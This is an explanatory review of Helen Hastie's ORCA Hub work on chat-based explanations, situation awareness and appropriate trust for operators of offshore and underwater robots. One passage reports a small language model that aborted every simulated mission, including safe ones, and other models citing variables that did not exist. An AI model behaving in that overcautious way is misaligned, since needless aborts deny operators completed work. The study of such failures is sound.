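# Helen Hastie's work on explainability and trust in the ORCA Hub offshore robotics programme

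## What was the ORCA Hub, and what was Hastie's part in it?

The ORCA Hub (Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets) was a UK research programme on robots that inspect and maintain offshore energy structures. Helen Hastie, a computer scientist then at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, studied how a person far from a robot can understand what it is doing and trust it as much as it deserves and no more. Robots of this kind are *remote autonomous systems*, which make some decisions themselves while the *operator* is too far away to watch them directly. The operator plans the mission, monitors it and can intervene.

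### Why energy companies want robots offshore

Danger is one reason, though it matters more in some industries than in others. On an oil or gas installation, the great fear is a fuel leak. Before anyone opens a pump or a length of pipe, workers have to isolate it, sealing it off from pressure and from the fluids in the rest of the plant. According to *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), a notice from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), failed isolations are among the main causes of hydrocarbon releases in UK waters, and many of those releases could kill if they caught fire. The inspector quoted in the notice blames people not following procedures that are mostly sound on paper, and robots will not fix that. But a robot that takes over routine inspection rounds leaves fewer people near the pipework when something leaks.

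Offshore wind is less deadly. The Energy Institute's *Offshore wind safety improves despite strong sector expansion* (2026) reports that members of G+, the industry's safety body, had no deaths and 93 lost-workday injuries in 69.2 million hours of work in 2025. Routine maintenance, manual handling and lifting were the riskiest activities. An inspection robot does no lifting, so the safety argument looks weaker in wind, and the case for using robots there has to depend more on cost and access.

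Britain has more than 2,800 offshore turbines, which supplied nearly a fifth of its electricity in 2025, as the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) reported in *Why the future of UK offshore wind might rely on climbing robots* (2026). Technicians need specialist vessels to reach the turbines, often through rough weather. Inspecting a turbine can require stopping it, and others may have to stop too because of the way they share a network. Older turbines need more frequent inspections because they are corroding and their welds are deteriorating. IMechE describes a robot called Squirrel that can examine the welds while the turbine keeps running. It has six wheels, weighs about 4 kg and clings to steel magnetically. It is still only semi-autonomous, and its grip weakens on paint and branding stickers.

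Deployment has nonetheless gone well past trials. Uncrewed surface vessels and autonomous underwater vehicles already inspect pipelines and cables and monitor wind farms, according to Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026). The magazine cites a count of 825 designs and prototypes from more than 300 suppliers, though this doesn't show how many are in use. A change in how companies pay may matter more to operators than the number of designs. Under what the trade calls data-as-a-service, the supplier owns the vehicle and runs the mission from a remote centre, and the energy company buys only the finished survey. The person watching the robot may then work for a different firm from the person who needs its results.

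Submerged vehicles are hard to watch in any case. Radio and Wi-Fi die out within centimetres in seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound. *NemeSys* (2025), a paper on steering such vehicles mid-mission, puts the typical capacity of an acoustic link below 10 kilobits per second, with long delays. Real links can be far slower. Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025), in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, built a small fleet whose link carries 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bits per second. Each status report uses 28 of those bytes for the vehicle's estimated position and orientation, its depth, and a string of bits that encodes its status, which leaves no room for a sentence. At one byte per letter, "propeller jammed, dropping weight and coming up" would fill two packets and delay the position reports of every vehicle in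 the fleet. The operator could send only one command back, which was to abort.

Poor communications push underwater vehicles towards high autonomy, whether or not anyone has shown that they are ready for it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) grades autonomy partly by how much attention the operator must give the machine. At "partial autonomy" the operator monitors everything and stands ready to intervene at once. At "high autonomy" the operator may leave the machine alone in set circumstances. A link of 60 bits per second makes partial autonomy close to impossible.

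### What "certification of assets" means

In the industry, an "asset" is a structure or piece of plant that its owner has to maintain, such as a platform, turbine or pipeline. The assets in the Hub's name are the structures being inspected, and the robots gather evidence about them.

Classification societies set technical standards for ships and offshore units and survey them for compliance. Their rules give the clearest example of how that evidence counts. Bureau Veritas' *Remote Inspection Techniques* (2025) allows drones, crawlers and underwater vehicles to photograph a structure or measure the thickness of its steel. A human surveyor, not the robot, then uses the results in decisions about classification or legally required certificates.

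The word "certification" is slightly out of date for British oil and gas installations, which once needed a Certificate of Fitness. According to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, a 1996 amendment introduced a different system, in which an independent and competent person verifies an installation's safety-critical parts. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* keep that principle. The company responsible for an installation must set up a scheme under which a verifier examines the critical equipment, tests it where appropriate, and reports what needs correcting, and the company must then act on the report. So "certification of assets" is best read broadly, as the whole process of showing an independent examiner that a structure is sound.

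Certifying the robot is a separate problem. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the applicable regulations, and a robot needs some certification before it goes near a gas platform. Where the air may be explosive, Bureau Veritas advises against using a robot unless it is certified under ATEX, the European rules for equipment in such atmospheres, or the space has first been made safe. Engineers know how to meet the ATEX requirement. MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with its electronics in sealed, nitrogen-filled chambers, flameproof housings around its battery and motors, and conductive feet to earth it.

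All of those measures stop the robot from igniting gas, but none of them tests whether it makes good decisions. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards cover autonomy little or not at all. A robot can therefore have every certificate its hardware needs without anyone independent having assessed its decisions.

The two problems are connected in practice. If an underwater vehicle cuts short its survey of a pipeline, the surveyor is left with a gap in the data. Whether the data already collected is still good depends on why the vehicle stopped. A jammed propeller may not have affected the earlier measurements, but a vehicle that had been flying nose-down for an hour may have pointed its sensors at the wrong thing.

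### Hastie's route to the problem

Hastie worked on speech before she worked on robots. Her doctorate, completed at Edinburgh in 2000, was on using dialogue and prosody (the rhythm and intonation of speech) in automatic speech recognition. She then worked in industrial research at AT&T and Lockheed Martin before joining Heriot-Watt in 2009, where her later projects included AI assistants for people using remote robots in defence and energy. In 2023 she became head of Edinburgh's School of Informatics.

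An assistant that operators can question in a chat window combines the two halves of Hastie's career. It is also based on the assumption that operators' difficulties with robots are partly a communication problem, because operators have questions that the robots can't answer. Someone trained in control engineering might not have started from that assumption.

### A vehicle that surfaces early

Suppose an underwater vehicle surfaces halfway through a pipeline survey without being told to. The operator's screen shows its position, a depth of zero and a status code, but the operator may still not know why it surfaced.

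Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, list the usual grounds for aborting a mission: a leak, a stuck propeller, a stuck actuator (one of the motors that move the fins), too much depth, or too little clearance above the seabed. Their vehicle runs on a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks that the software repeats continually in a fixed order, starting with safety. In their example, the vehicle is heading for its next waypoint when the leak check fails. The software sets a "mission aborted" flag, drops a weight and sends the vehicle up. The leak may stop as the vehicle rises and the water pressure falls, but the flag stays set, so the vehicle continues to the surface and waits there for collection.

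The leak sensor may read dry by the time the operator looks, in which case the vehicle's current state no longer explains what it did. Only a record from the moment of decision would. A behaviour tree at least makes that record simple to keep, because one identifiable check failed. The remaining work is to tell the operator in words which check it was.

In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) simulated a fault, based on real incidents, in which a heavy battery slides forward inside the hull of an autonomous underwater vehicle and the nose drops. The elevator, the tail fin that controls pitch, swings as far as it can to bring the nose back up, but this fails if the battery has moved far enough. The vehicle's anomaly detector registers that something is out of bounds but doesn't identify the cause. The researchers then gave the sensor data to a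 language model and asked it for a ranked diagnosis and a decision to continue or abort.

Over 480 trials with four models, the strongest, GPT-5.5, had the true cause among its top three guesses 85 to 90% of the time, depending on how much engineering guidance it received. The best of the three small models that could run without a link to shore did so 60 to 78% of the time. Weaker models often named the elevator as the cause, although the data showed it moving exactly as commanded. One small model, Gemma 4, aborted every time, including in the 60 trials where the vehicle's centre of gravity had moved by only half a centimetre and it could safely have carried on. These were off-the-shelf models with only one attempt at each diagnosis, so better figures are surely possible. But the operator also has to consider that the vehicle may have surfaced for no good reason and that the explanation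 on the screen may be wrong.

Hastie's field has a set of terms for what this operator lacks, and the terms are easy to run together.

*Transparency* is about the information that reaches the operator. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper Hastie co-authored on a draft engineering standard, requires this information to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. Here, "Survey complete" would not be honest, and a battery reading would probably not be relevant to the causes. The bare status code is meaningful only to an operator who knows the code.

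*Explainability* is the part of transparency that is accessible to people who are not experts. A full log of every check in the behaviour tree might satisfy the engineer who wrote the software but be useless to anyone else. The explanation "I detected a leak, so I dropped my weight and came up" works for both, though it leaves out how much water set off the sensor. Winfield and colleagues caution more generally that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent. Offshore operators are hard to class as experts or non-experts, since they may know a great deal about the sea and vehicles but very little about the software on board.

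*Situation awareness* is a state of the operator's mind. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who first defined it formally in 1988, divides it into perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. Our operator has perceived that the vehicle is at the surface. Understanding would mean knowing that it aborted because of a leak. Prediction would mean knowing that it will stay where it is until somebody fetches it, and that half the pipeline will go unsurveyed this week. Critics have complained that the idea can become circular when people take a bad decision as proof that the operator lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the decision. A study avoids this only if it measures what operators know separately from how well they perform.

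A *mental model*, a person's working picture of how the system behaves and why, lasts longer because the operator carries it from one mission to the next. Winfield and colleagues suggest that people build one by asking first "why did you do that?" and then the harder question of what the robot would do if something else happened. An operator who forms the wrong model from the sliding-battery case, and concludes that the elevator is unreliable, will have a working elevator replaced, and the nose will drop again on the next dive.

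*Trust* is the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty. The other terms concern what a person is told or knows, and trust doesn't always increase with either. An operator who understands exactly why the vehicle surfaced may trust it less, and reasonably so if it aborts whenever its centre of gravity moves by half a centimetre. An operator may also trust the vehicle completely without understanding it, because it has always come back. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, if the vehicle surfaces early and reports a broken elevator, the operator needs to know whether to order the part.

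## How did the interfaces explain a robot's behaviour, and did operators understand more?

Hastie's group gave its explanations through MIRIAM, a chat window developed with SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for underwater vehicles. Operators type questions into the window, which sits beside SeeTrack, the commercial SeeByte control screen they already know. SeeTrack shows the vehicle's track on a map and its status in a table.

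Operators have plenty to ask about because the vehicles don't follow a fixed route. SeeByte's autonomy software, Neptune, takes a list of objectives, such as surveying an area or going back to look at a suspected unexploded mine, and works out a provisional plan. Once under way, a vehicle may depart from that plan if the current changes or a sensor detects something new.

*MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges funding from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, which may explain the mine, and from a fellowship that Hastie held, but not from the ORCA Hub. The Hub helped fund the 2018 work, which added explanations and tested the interface on people.

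### From a question to an answer

MIRIAM works from a database that grows during the mission. The database contains the mission plan, the status updates that Neptune passes on from the vehicle, and reports from an earlier program that summarised missions in words.

*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIRIAM answers an operator's typed questions, such as "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" A parser first turns the question into a formal request. It takes vehicle names from the mission plan, so nobody has to program them in, and it can handle a follow-up such as "What about vehicle1?" A second component decides whether to look up the answer or ask the operator to clarify. A third puts the result into a ready-made sentence, such as "The battery level is 62 percent". MIRIAM also sends messages unprompted when a fault appears, the battery runs low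 or the vehicle moves to a new objective, and it pins the critical ones.

All three components follow hand-written rules. This was already a little old-fashioned in 2018, but the customers, who included the military and energy companies, wanted the system to describe the same situation in the same words every time.

The design also suits slow acoustic links, because the vehicle sends only a few bytes of status and software at the operator's end generates the text. However, the answers can be no more current or complete than the status data that arrives.

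### Did the chat window help operators keep track?

Robb and colleagues tested MIRIAM on 16 employees of the company that makes SeeTrack, all of whom had helped develop SeeTrack. Two of the paper's authors also worked there. Each participant watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the chat window live beside the map. The experimenter paused the mission at eight set points and asked a question aloud each time. Some questions tested perception (what is the vehicle's current objective?), some comprehension, and some prediction (is there enough battery to reach the recovery point?). The researchers measured situation awareness by the share of correct answers.

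Participants answered 85% of the questions correctly on average, and reported where they had found each answer. Although they had helped to build SeeTrack, they used chat more, for an average of 6.3 of the eight answers compared with 3.9 for SeeTrack. They used both for some answers. Participants who used chat more also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how strongly each person prefers to think in diagrams. Those who relied more on SeeTrack tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.58.

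Robb and colleagues read this as evidence that chat supports situation awareness. The result is suggestive, but every participant had both displays, so there was no comparison with SeeTrack alone. Perhaps the more attentive participants also typed more questions. Participants also seem to have been free to look up each answer after hearing the question, and a chat window makes it easy to look up "total mission progress". Finding a fact quickly is useful in a control room, but it is different from already having it in mind when something goes wrong.

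The test conditions also favoured MIRIAM, because its database held every event and status update from the simulated mission, whereas a real acoustic link would have lost some. It still answered only 79% of all queries appropriately, or 86% excluding misspellings and questions beyond its scope. Participants rated the combined display about 76 out of 100 for usability, but their median satisfaction with the chat was 3 out of 5.

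This version of MIRIAM reported what was happening but did not explain the vehicle's behaviour. One participant complained that it could report a "general electric fault" but could not explain what that was.

### Where the "why" answers came from

The reasons came from an expert, not from the vehicle's software. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes how the expert watched recordings of missions in SeeTrack and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree, with a behaviour at the top and its possible reasons below.

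One of their examples is a vehicle that starts spiralling upwards. It may be heading for the surface to get a GPS fix, since satellite signals don't reach it underwater, or it may be moving to its safe travelling depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks why, the program compares each branch with the vehicle's current status and the mission history. It then lists the reasons that fit and labels each as high (above 80%), medium (40 to 80%) or low (below 40%) confidence. The researchers chose these cut-offs with the expert. If the operator asks again a few minutes later, new data may have narrowed the list to one high-confidence reason.

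The tree can also answer some "why not" questions. For example, an operator who notices that the vehicle hasn't taken a GPS fix for a while can ask why not, and learn that the rules forbid fixes on the current leg of the mission.

The method doesn't require access to the software's internals, so it should work for any vehicle, including one that runs on a neural network. The expert comes from the same profession as the operators, so the explanations are likely to use their vocabulary and reflect their assumptions. But the operator gets an informed observer's account of the vehicle. If the software acted for a reason that never occurred to the expert, the tree has no branch for it. Transparency depends on showing the actual causes of the vehicle's behaviour, and the 2018 papers on the method report no check of the tree against the software's own decisions.

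For example, a vehicle might surface halfway through its survey. In a tree of possible reasons invented for this illustration, "coming up early" branches into a GPS fix, a move to safe depth and an abort. "Abort" then branches into a leak, a stuck propeller and a stuck fin.

At first the operator can see only that the vehicle's depth is decreasing. All three branches fit, so the program lists them all, none with high confidence. Then the vehicle reaches the surface, gets its position and stays there. A vehicle that had come up for a fix would have gone back down, and one moving to safe depth would have stopped at 5 metres, so the program now reports an abort with high confidence.

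Finding the reason for the abort is harder. If the vehicle sent a leak warning on its way up, the warning is in the mission history, and the program can identify the leak even though the sensor now reads dry. If that packet was lost, the program can only list the three reasons for aborting, each with low confidence. If the real cause was a battery sliding forward inside the hull, which the expert had never seen happen, it won't be on the list. The program may well give the stuck fin as the cause, and the operator will then order a part that doesn't fix the fault.

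### Several reasons, briefly put

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) asked how much of the tree an operator should see, varying the number of reasons and the detail in each. A brief reason for the upward spiral was that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix. The detailed version added that it was doing this at the start of the survey to improve data quality.

The 21 participants worked on software for underwater vehicles, some as operators. They were in three groups of seven, and each group saw one style of explanation. Everyone watched the same three videos of a mission, in which an operator questioned MIRIAM about a downward spiral, an upward spiral and a target that the vehicle had not visited. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the explanations had increased their understanding of how such vehicles work and of what the ones in the videos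 were doing. They filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

| Explanation style | How vehicles work (1–7) | What they were doing (1–7) | Worth reading (1–7) | Trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, brief | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 72.0 |
| Several reasons, detailed | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 76.7 |
| One reason, detailed | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 68.4 |

Explanations that briefly gave several reasons scored highest on both ratings of understanding, and these were the only statistically significant differences. In a 2013 study of song recommendations, Kulesza and colleagues found that people understood most when they got several reasons in full detail. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their participants already knew the detail and found it distracting. This is plausible, since the group had rated its prior understanding of such vehicles at more than 6 out of 7. The result may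 therefore not hold for newcomers.

The second video shows why giving a single reason can be counterproductive. MIRIAM's most likely reason for the upward spiral changed between the first answer and the second. People who had seen a list of reasons could see one become more likely than another, while people who had seen only the most likely reason saw just that the answer had changed. Yet by the third video the single-reason group gave the highest ratings of all for understanding how the vehicles work, although with seven people in a group, that could easily be noise.

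The study can't settle whether operators understood more, partly because it had no group without explanations. Participants also only reported whether they felt they understood more, and did not have to predict what the vehicle would do next. A fluent but wrong explanation could score well on such self-reports.

The statistics also look unreliable. The paper reports a test statistic of 17.8 for the average of the two understanding ratings. With 21 people in three equal groups, the statistic could be that high only if the groups' scores barely overlapped, but they overlapped a great deal. The researchers probably treated each person's repeated ratings as if they came from different people, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

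Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) later wrote in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, another paper that the Hub funded, that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models. The earlier study had no comparison group, so even this modest claim goes beyond the evidence.

### Taking the reasons from the robot itself

Later researchers tried to tie explanations more closely to the robot's actual decisions. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes a decision tree distilled from an underwater vehicle's behaviour, with sentences attached to the tree's output. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023), Gavriilidis, Munafo, Hastie and colleagues still began by interviewing an expert, but then used simulated missions to test whether the resulting tree covered what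 the vehicles did.

A robot's behaviour can be explained more directly if the robot already runs on a behaviour tree, like the vehicle that dropped its weight after a leak. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) save a snapshot of the tree and the robot's state at each step. Their software uses the tree's structure and some hand-written knowledge about the robot's surroundings to map which variables affect which decisions. To answer "why did you do A and not B?", it searches for changes to those variables that would have produced B. In their example, a robot that runs memory exercises ends a task because it estimated the user's frustration at 0.8. It would have repeated the sequence if the estimate had been 0.7 or lower.

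For the surfacing vehicle, the equivalent answer would be that it surfaced because the leak check failed, and that it would have continued to its next waypoint if the check had passed. This reason comes from the mechanism that made the decision. The method assumes that the robot's behaviour contains no randomness and that somebody has described its surroundings correctly. It can also produce too many explanations, averaging nearly 19 per question in one set of trials. Love and colleagues haven't yet tested it with users.

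### Templates or language models?

Language models could replace MIRIAM's stock sentences and accept questions in any wording, but Love and colleagues object that a model's explanation isn't guaranteed to match the robot's reasoning. They gave two models the same information as their own method and measured how often each named the factor that had changed the robot's behaviour. Their method always named it, while the language models did so between 6% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. In 188 of its 190 explanations with the simpler prompt, the smaller model cited variables that didn't exist.

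Those figures are weak evidence about the best current models, because Love and colleagues used small ones that run on a local machine. They concede that a better-designed system might do better. In Halba and colleagues' fault trials, GPT-5.5 outperformed the small models. Software that writes its explanations on shore, as MIRIAM does, can use a model of any size. The lack of a guarantee is the more lasting objection, because an operator can't tell from the wording which explanations are wrong.

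There is some evidence that people prefer templates anyway. Love and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by LeMasurier and colleagues, *Templated vs. Generative*, which found a language model's explanations of robot failures less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference among 21 people from robotics companies and universities. Hastie co-authored the paper, but the Hub did not fund it. Participants chose expert-written templates 70% of the time and language-model text 15%, and most of the remaining choices were for both. But each question offered two templates and only one model-written text, so random choices would have favoured templates two to one. Participants still preferred templates after correcting for this, but by much less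 than 70 to 15.

The same participants also took a situation awareness test with three styles of explanation. Guessing would have scored 33%. They got 76% of answers right with causal explanations (why the vehicle is doing this), 70% with contrastive ones (why it isn't doing something else) and 60% with counterfactual ones (what it would do if something changed). With causal explanations, they answered every question about the vehicle's decisions correctly but only 47% of those about where things were, compared with about 77% for each of the other styles. These differences may partly reflect how the explanations were presented, because the causal ones appeared as captions while participants had to select a question to see the others. Participants could also see the mission on video, so they would probably have done better than guessing without any explanation.

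One compromise is to have a formal method find the reason and a language model phrase it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that extracts the relevant path through a decision tree and gives it to a language model to phrase. Laypeople found the results as helpful as a human expert's explanations for predicting the system's next action. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, take their facts from a structured knowledge base instead. The language model made the explanations shorter and clearer without changing their meaning, though the researchers judged this by automatic measures of the text. This looks like the best available design for an offshore operator, provided the original reason stays on record so that anyone can check the wording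 against it.

All of this work gives a prominent place to "why", which may not be what users most want to know. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched or read about household robots at work. Questions about how the robot would cope with a hypothetical difficulty and how it made sure it was acting correctly ranked highest in importance, while why-questions ranked second from bottom. The participants were members of the public thinking about laundry and dishes, and an operator whose vehicle has just surfaced early surely wants to know why. But the operator's next question is likely to be whether it will happen again on the next dive, and a tree of reasons for past behaviour does not answer that well.

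## Do explanations lead people to trust a robot by the right amount?

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. An operator who orders a new elevator because of a fault report is relying on that report, however much they say they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. An operator whose only contact with a submerged vehicle is a 60-bit-per-second link is often in that position.

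Researchers tend to count higher trust as a benefit of explanation. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, for example, reports that people rated more explainable robots higher for trust and acceptance. But higher trust is a benefit only if the robot deserves it. Even the best model in Halba and colleagues' fault trials sometimes missed the true cause, and an operator who trusted it completely would have acted on those errors too.

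Explanations can also restore trust after a failure. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining a failure as an error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a deliberate choice repaired only people's view of the partner's ability, not of its benevolence or integrity. But explaining an error doesn't fix it. If a loose battery made the vehicle surface early, the vehicle will probably do so again, and an operator whose trust has recovered will be less prepared for it.

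A trust questionnaire can't show whether people trust a robot too much or too little, because there is no correct score to compare their answers with. The 2018 study of MIRIAM's explanations, for example, doesn't show whether its participants' trust scores were too high or too low.

### Counting the cases that matter

To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, researchers need to know when its advice was right and what each person would have decided without it. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again.

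Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this set-up in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switched to the advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person kept their decision. The ideal score on each is 1.

In an invented example, a vehicle surfaces early on 100 dives. Each time, the operator decides whether it needs a repair, reads a program's yes-or-no advice and the reasons for it, and then decides again. Workshop staff later find out whether each early surfacing called for a repair.

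| Operator's first decision | Program's advice | Dives | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The operator switched to the program's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where switching was correct, so relative AI reliance is 0.75. The operator kept their own answer in only 4 of the 10 cases where they had been right and the program was wrong, so relative self-reliance is 0.40.

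When the operator's first decision was right and the program's advice was wrong, the operator switched to the program's advice six times out of ten. Overall figures would hide this. The final decision matched the program's advice on 91 dives and was right on 79, compared with 70 for the operator's first decisions, and a manager would probably be pleased with both results.

Now suppose the explanation is more persuasive, and the operator switches in 18 of the 20 cases but holds firm in only 2 of the 10. Accuracy rises to 80 out of 100, the same as the program would have scored alone, even though the operator has almost stopped catching its mistakes.

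These measures need a lot of data. A result of four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 0.7, and an offshore team might wait a long time for ten dives on which the program was wrong and the operator was right. Someone also has to find out what happened on each dive, which is easier for a jammed propeller than for a leak sensor that has since dried out.

### A robot that makes mistakes

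*Transparency in HRI* (Nesset, Robb and colleagues, 2021), from Hastie's group, examined how people responded to errors by a hospital robot that triaged patients arriving with suspected Covid-19. The University of Edinburgh's research portal links the paper to the ORCA Hub. The robot's errors affected trust, as earlier research had found, but the effect depended on how transparent the interaction was. High transparency also led participants to make better-informed decisions about their health.

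The finding about decisions is more useful here because it concerns what people did with the robot's information. But people can decide better either because they catch a robot's errors or because they follow its good advice more often, and only catching errors protects them from a faulty robot. Patients can also check the robot against how they feel, whereas an operator on shore has no independent sense of what is happening inside a vehicle.

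In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured the two kinds of improvement separately. They asked 131 undergraduates to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A program called the Recommender suggested one, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, with adjustments for conditions such as rain. Its advice was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

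For half the missions, the students saw only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw bar charts of its calculations. The Recommender made mistakes by overlooking a condition or miscalculating the effect, so anyone who compared the charts with the map could find them.

With the charts, students accepted right advice 91% of the time, up from 86%. They rejected wrong advice about as often with the charts (73%) as without them (72%). Their trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. In 100 missions, a student with the charts took about four more good recommendations and still followed about seven of the 25 bad ones. Students also made their correct decisions about a second faster with the charts, so they probably weren't checking them very closely.

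When the acceptance and rejection rates are combined, the students were still more accurate overall with the charts (about 87%) than without them (about 83%). In training, they had picked the right vehicle 83% of the time with no help, which was better than the Recommender's 75%. Since they had also had more practice by the time they used the Recommender, it seems to have been of little use to them without an explanation.

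In other experiments, people trusted automation more but were no better protected from its errors. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised trust in an automated aid from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7. Participants followed the aid on 71% of the trials where it was wrong, and the explanation did not change that. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

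An explanation can change what people believe about a problem without clearly changing what they do. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a video of a household robot that gave 4 pm as the time for some medication, when the user remembered 5 pm. One version of the robot only repeated the time. The transparent version cited its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account.

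Half the people who saw the first version thought the user had probably made a mistake. With the transparent version, 22% thought so, and 35% suspected that somebody else had changed the robot's information, compared with 5% for the first version. Yet most people in both groups would have taken the medication at 4 pm. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the transparent version and 73% followed the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

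Wang and colleagues go too far in calling this a tendency towards overtrust. The scenario measures reliance, but it doesn't establish which time was correct, so it can't show whether the reliance was appropriate.

### When explanations do help

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, with mixed results. In their summary, example-based explanations (which point to similar cases), feature-based explanations (which show which inputs counted most) and displays of the system's uncertainty had no effect. Several measures that made people think harder did help, such as asking for a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which gets people to engage with a problem before they accept an answer.

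One type of explanation, the deductive kind, did have a positive effect in a single study. Deductive explanations apply a general rule to the case at hand, such as "The rule is to abort if the leak check fails, and the leak check failed." A vehicle that runs on a behaviour tree could supply explanations like this. MIRIAM's explanations instead start from the behaviour that the operator can see and give reasons that might account for it. It would be worth testing whether that difference affects how well operators catch mistakes.

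The best argument for explanations is that they can help people who trust a system too little. With the charts, the students rejected correct advice 9% of the time instead of 14%. An operator who has seen a vehicle abort for no good reason might ignore the next abort, and an explanation that correctly reports a leak could prevent that.

Explanations may also help people notice a system's mistakes if they already have reason to look for them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues used a similar vehicle-selection task but told participants beforehand how reliable the Recommender was. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary of the results, greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low. When reliability was high, people accepted more of the wrong advice, and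 transparency didn't correct this. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants may not have examined the explanation closely enough.

A company is unlikely to deploy an offshore vehicle that is wrong a quarter of the time, so its operators will mostly work with reliable machines. That is the condition in which explanations helped people least to catch errors.

Showing the system's confidence, which might tell an operator when to check its advice more carefully, brought no overall benefit in Tatasciore and colleagues' study. About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). Students rejected more of the wrong advice when confidence was lower (74%, against 64% when it was higher), but they also rejected more of the right advice.

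Professionals have had the same difficulty. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft in flight while a system advised them. Pilots who could see the system's current confidence were less likely to follow it blindly than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, many reported that they disagreed with any low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

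MIRIAM attached similar labels to its reasons, so an operator who used the pilots' strategy would dismiss a whole list of low-confidence reasons even if it included the true cause.

### From students to offshore operators

Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 used novices and only 2 used people with relevant expertise. Trained operators may do better, because people without expertise lean more heavily on advice, especially when a task is hard, and people are less inclined to over-rely when they have a lot to gain from a right answer. An operator who may lose a vehicle has more reason to check a bar chart than a student with course credit at stake. But the review also lists domain knowledge among the influences that made reliance less appropriate, again on the basis of one study, so training may not solve the problem.

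Hastie and her colleagues used a task closer to offshore work in *Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023). Participants had a few minutes to put out a simulated fire on an offshore platform by directing two drones and two wheeled robots through a talking assistant. The assistant was either a robotic head with facial expressions or a smart speaker, and a hidden experimenter chose what it said. The study compared these two forms rather than the assistant's explanations, and nearly all of the 31 participants were students.

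The trust result depended on how the researchers asked the question. On a 14-item questionnaire, the head and the speaker scored nearly the same, at 83.6 and 83.0 out of 100. But when the researchers asked participants directly which assistant they would trust more in an emergency, significantly more chose the head. Neither result shows whether participants would have noticed if the assistant had sent the wrong robot.

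Even with more realistic participants, the experiments would also differ from the offshore job in decision time and feedback. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study had 25 seconds for each decision and learned immediately afterwards whether they and the Recommender had been right. Over 200 missions, they had plenty of chances to learn the Recommender's weaknesses. An operator may have hours to think about why a vehicle surfaced early, which should help, but may not find out the true cause until it is back in a workshop, if at all.

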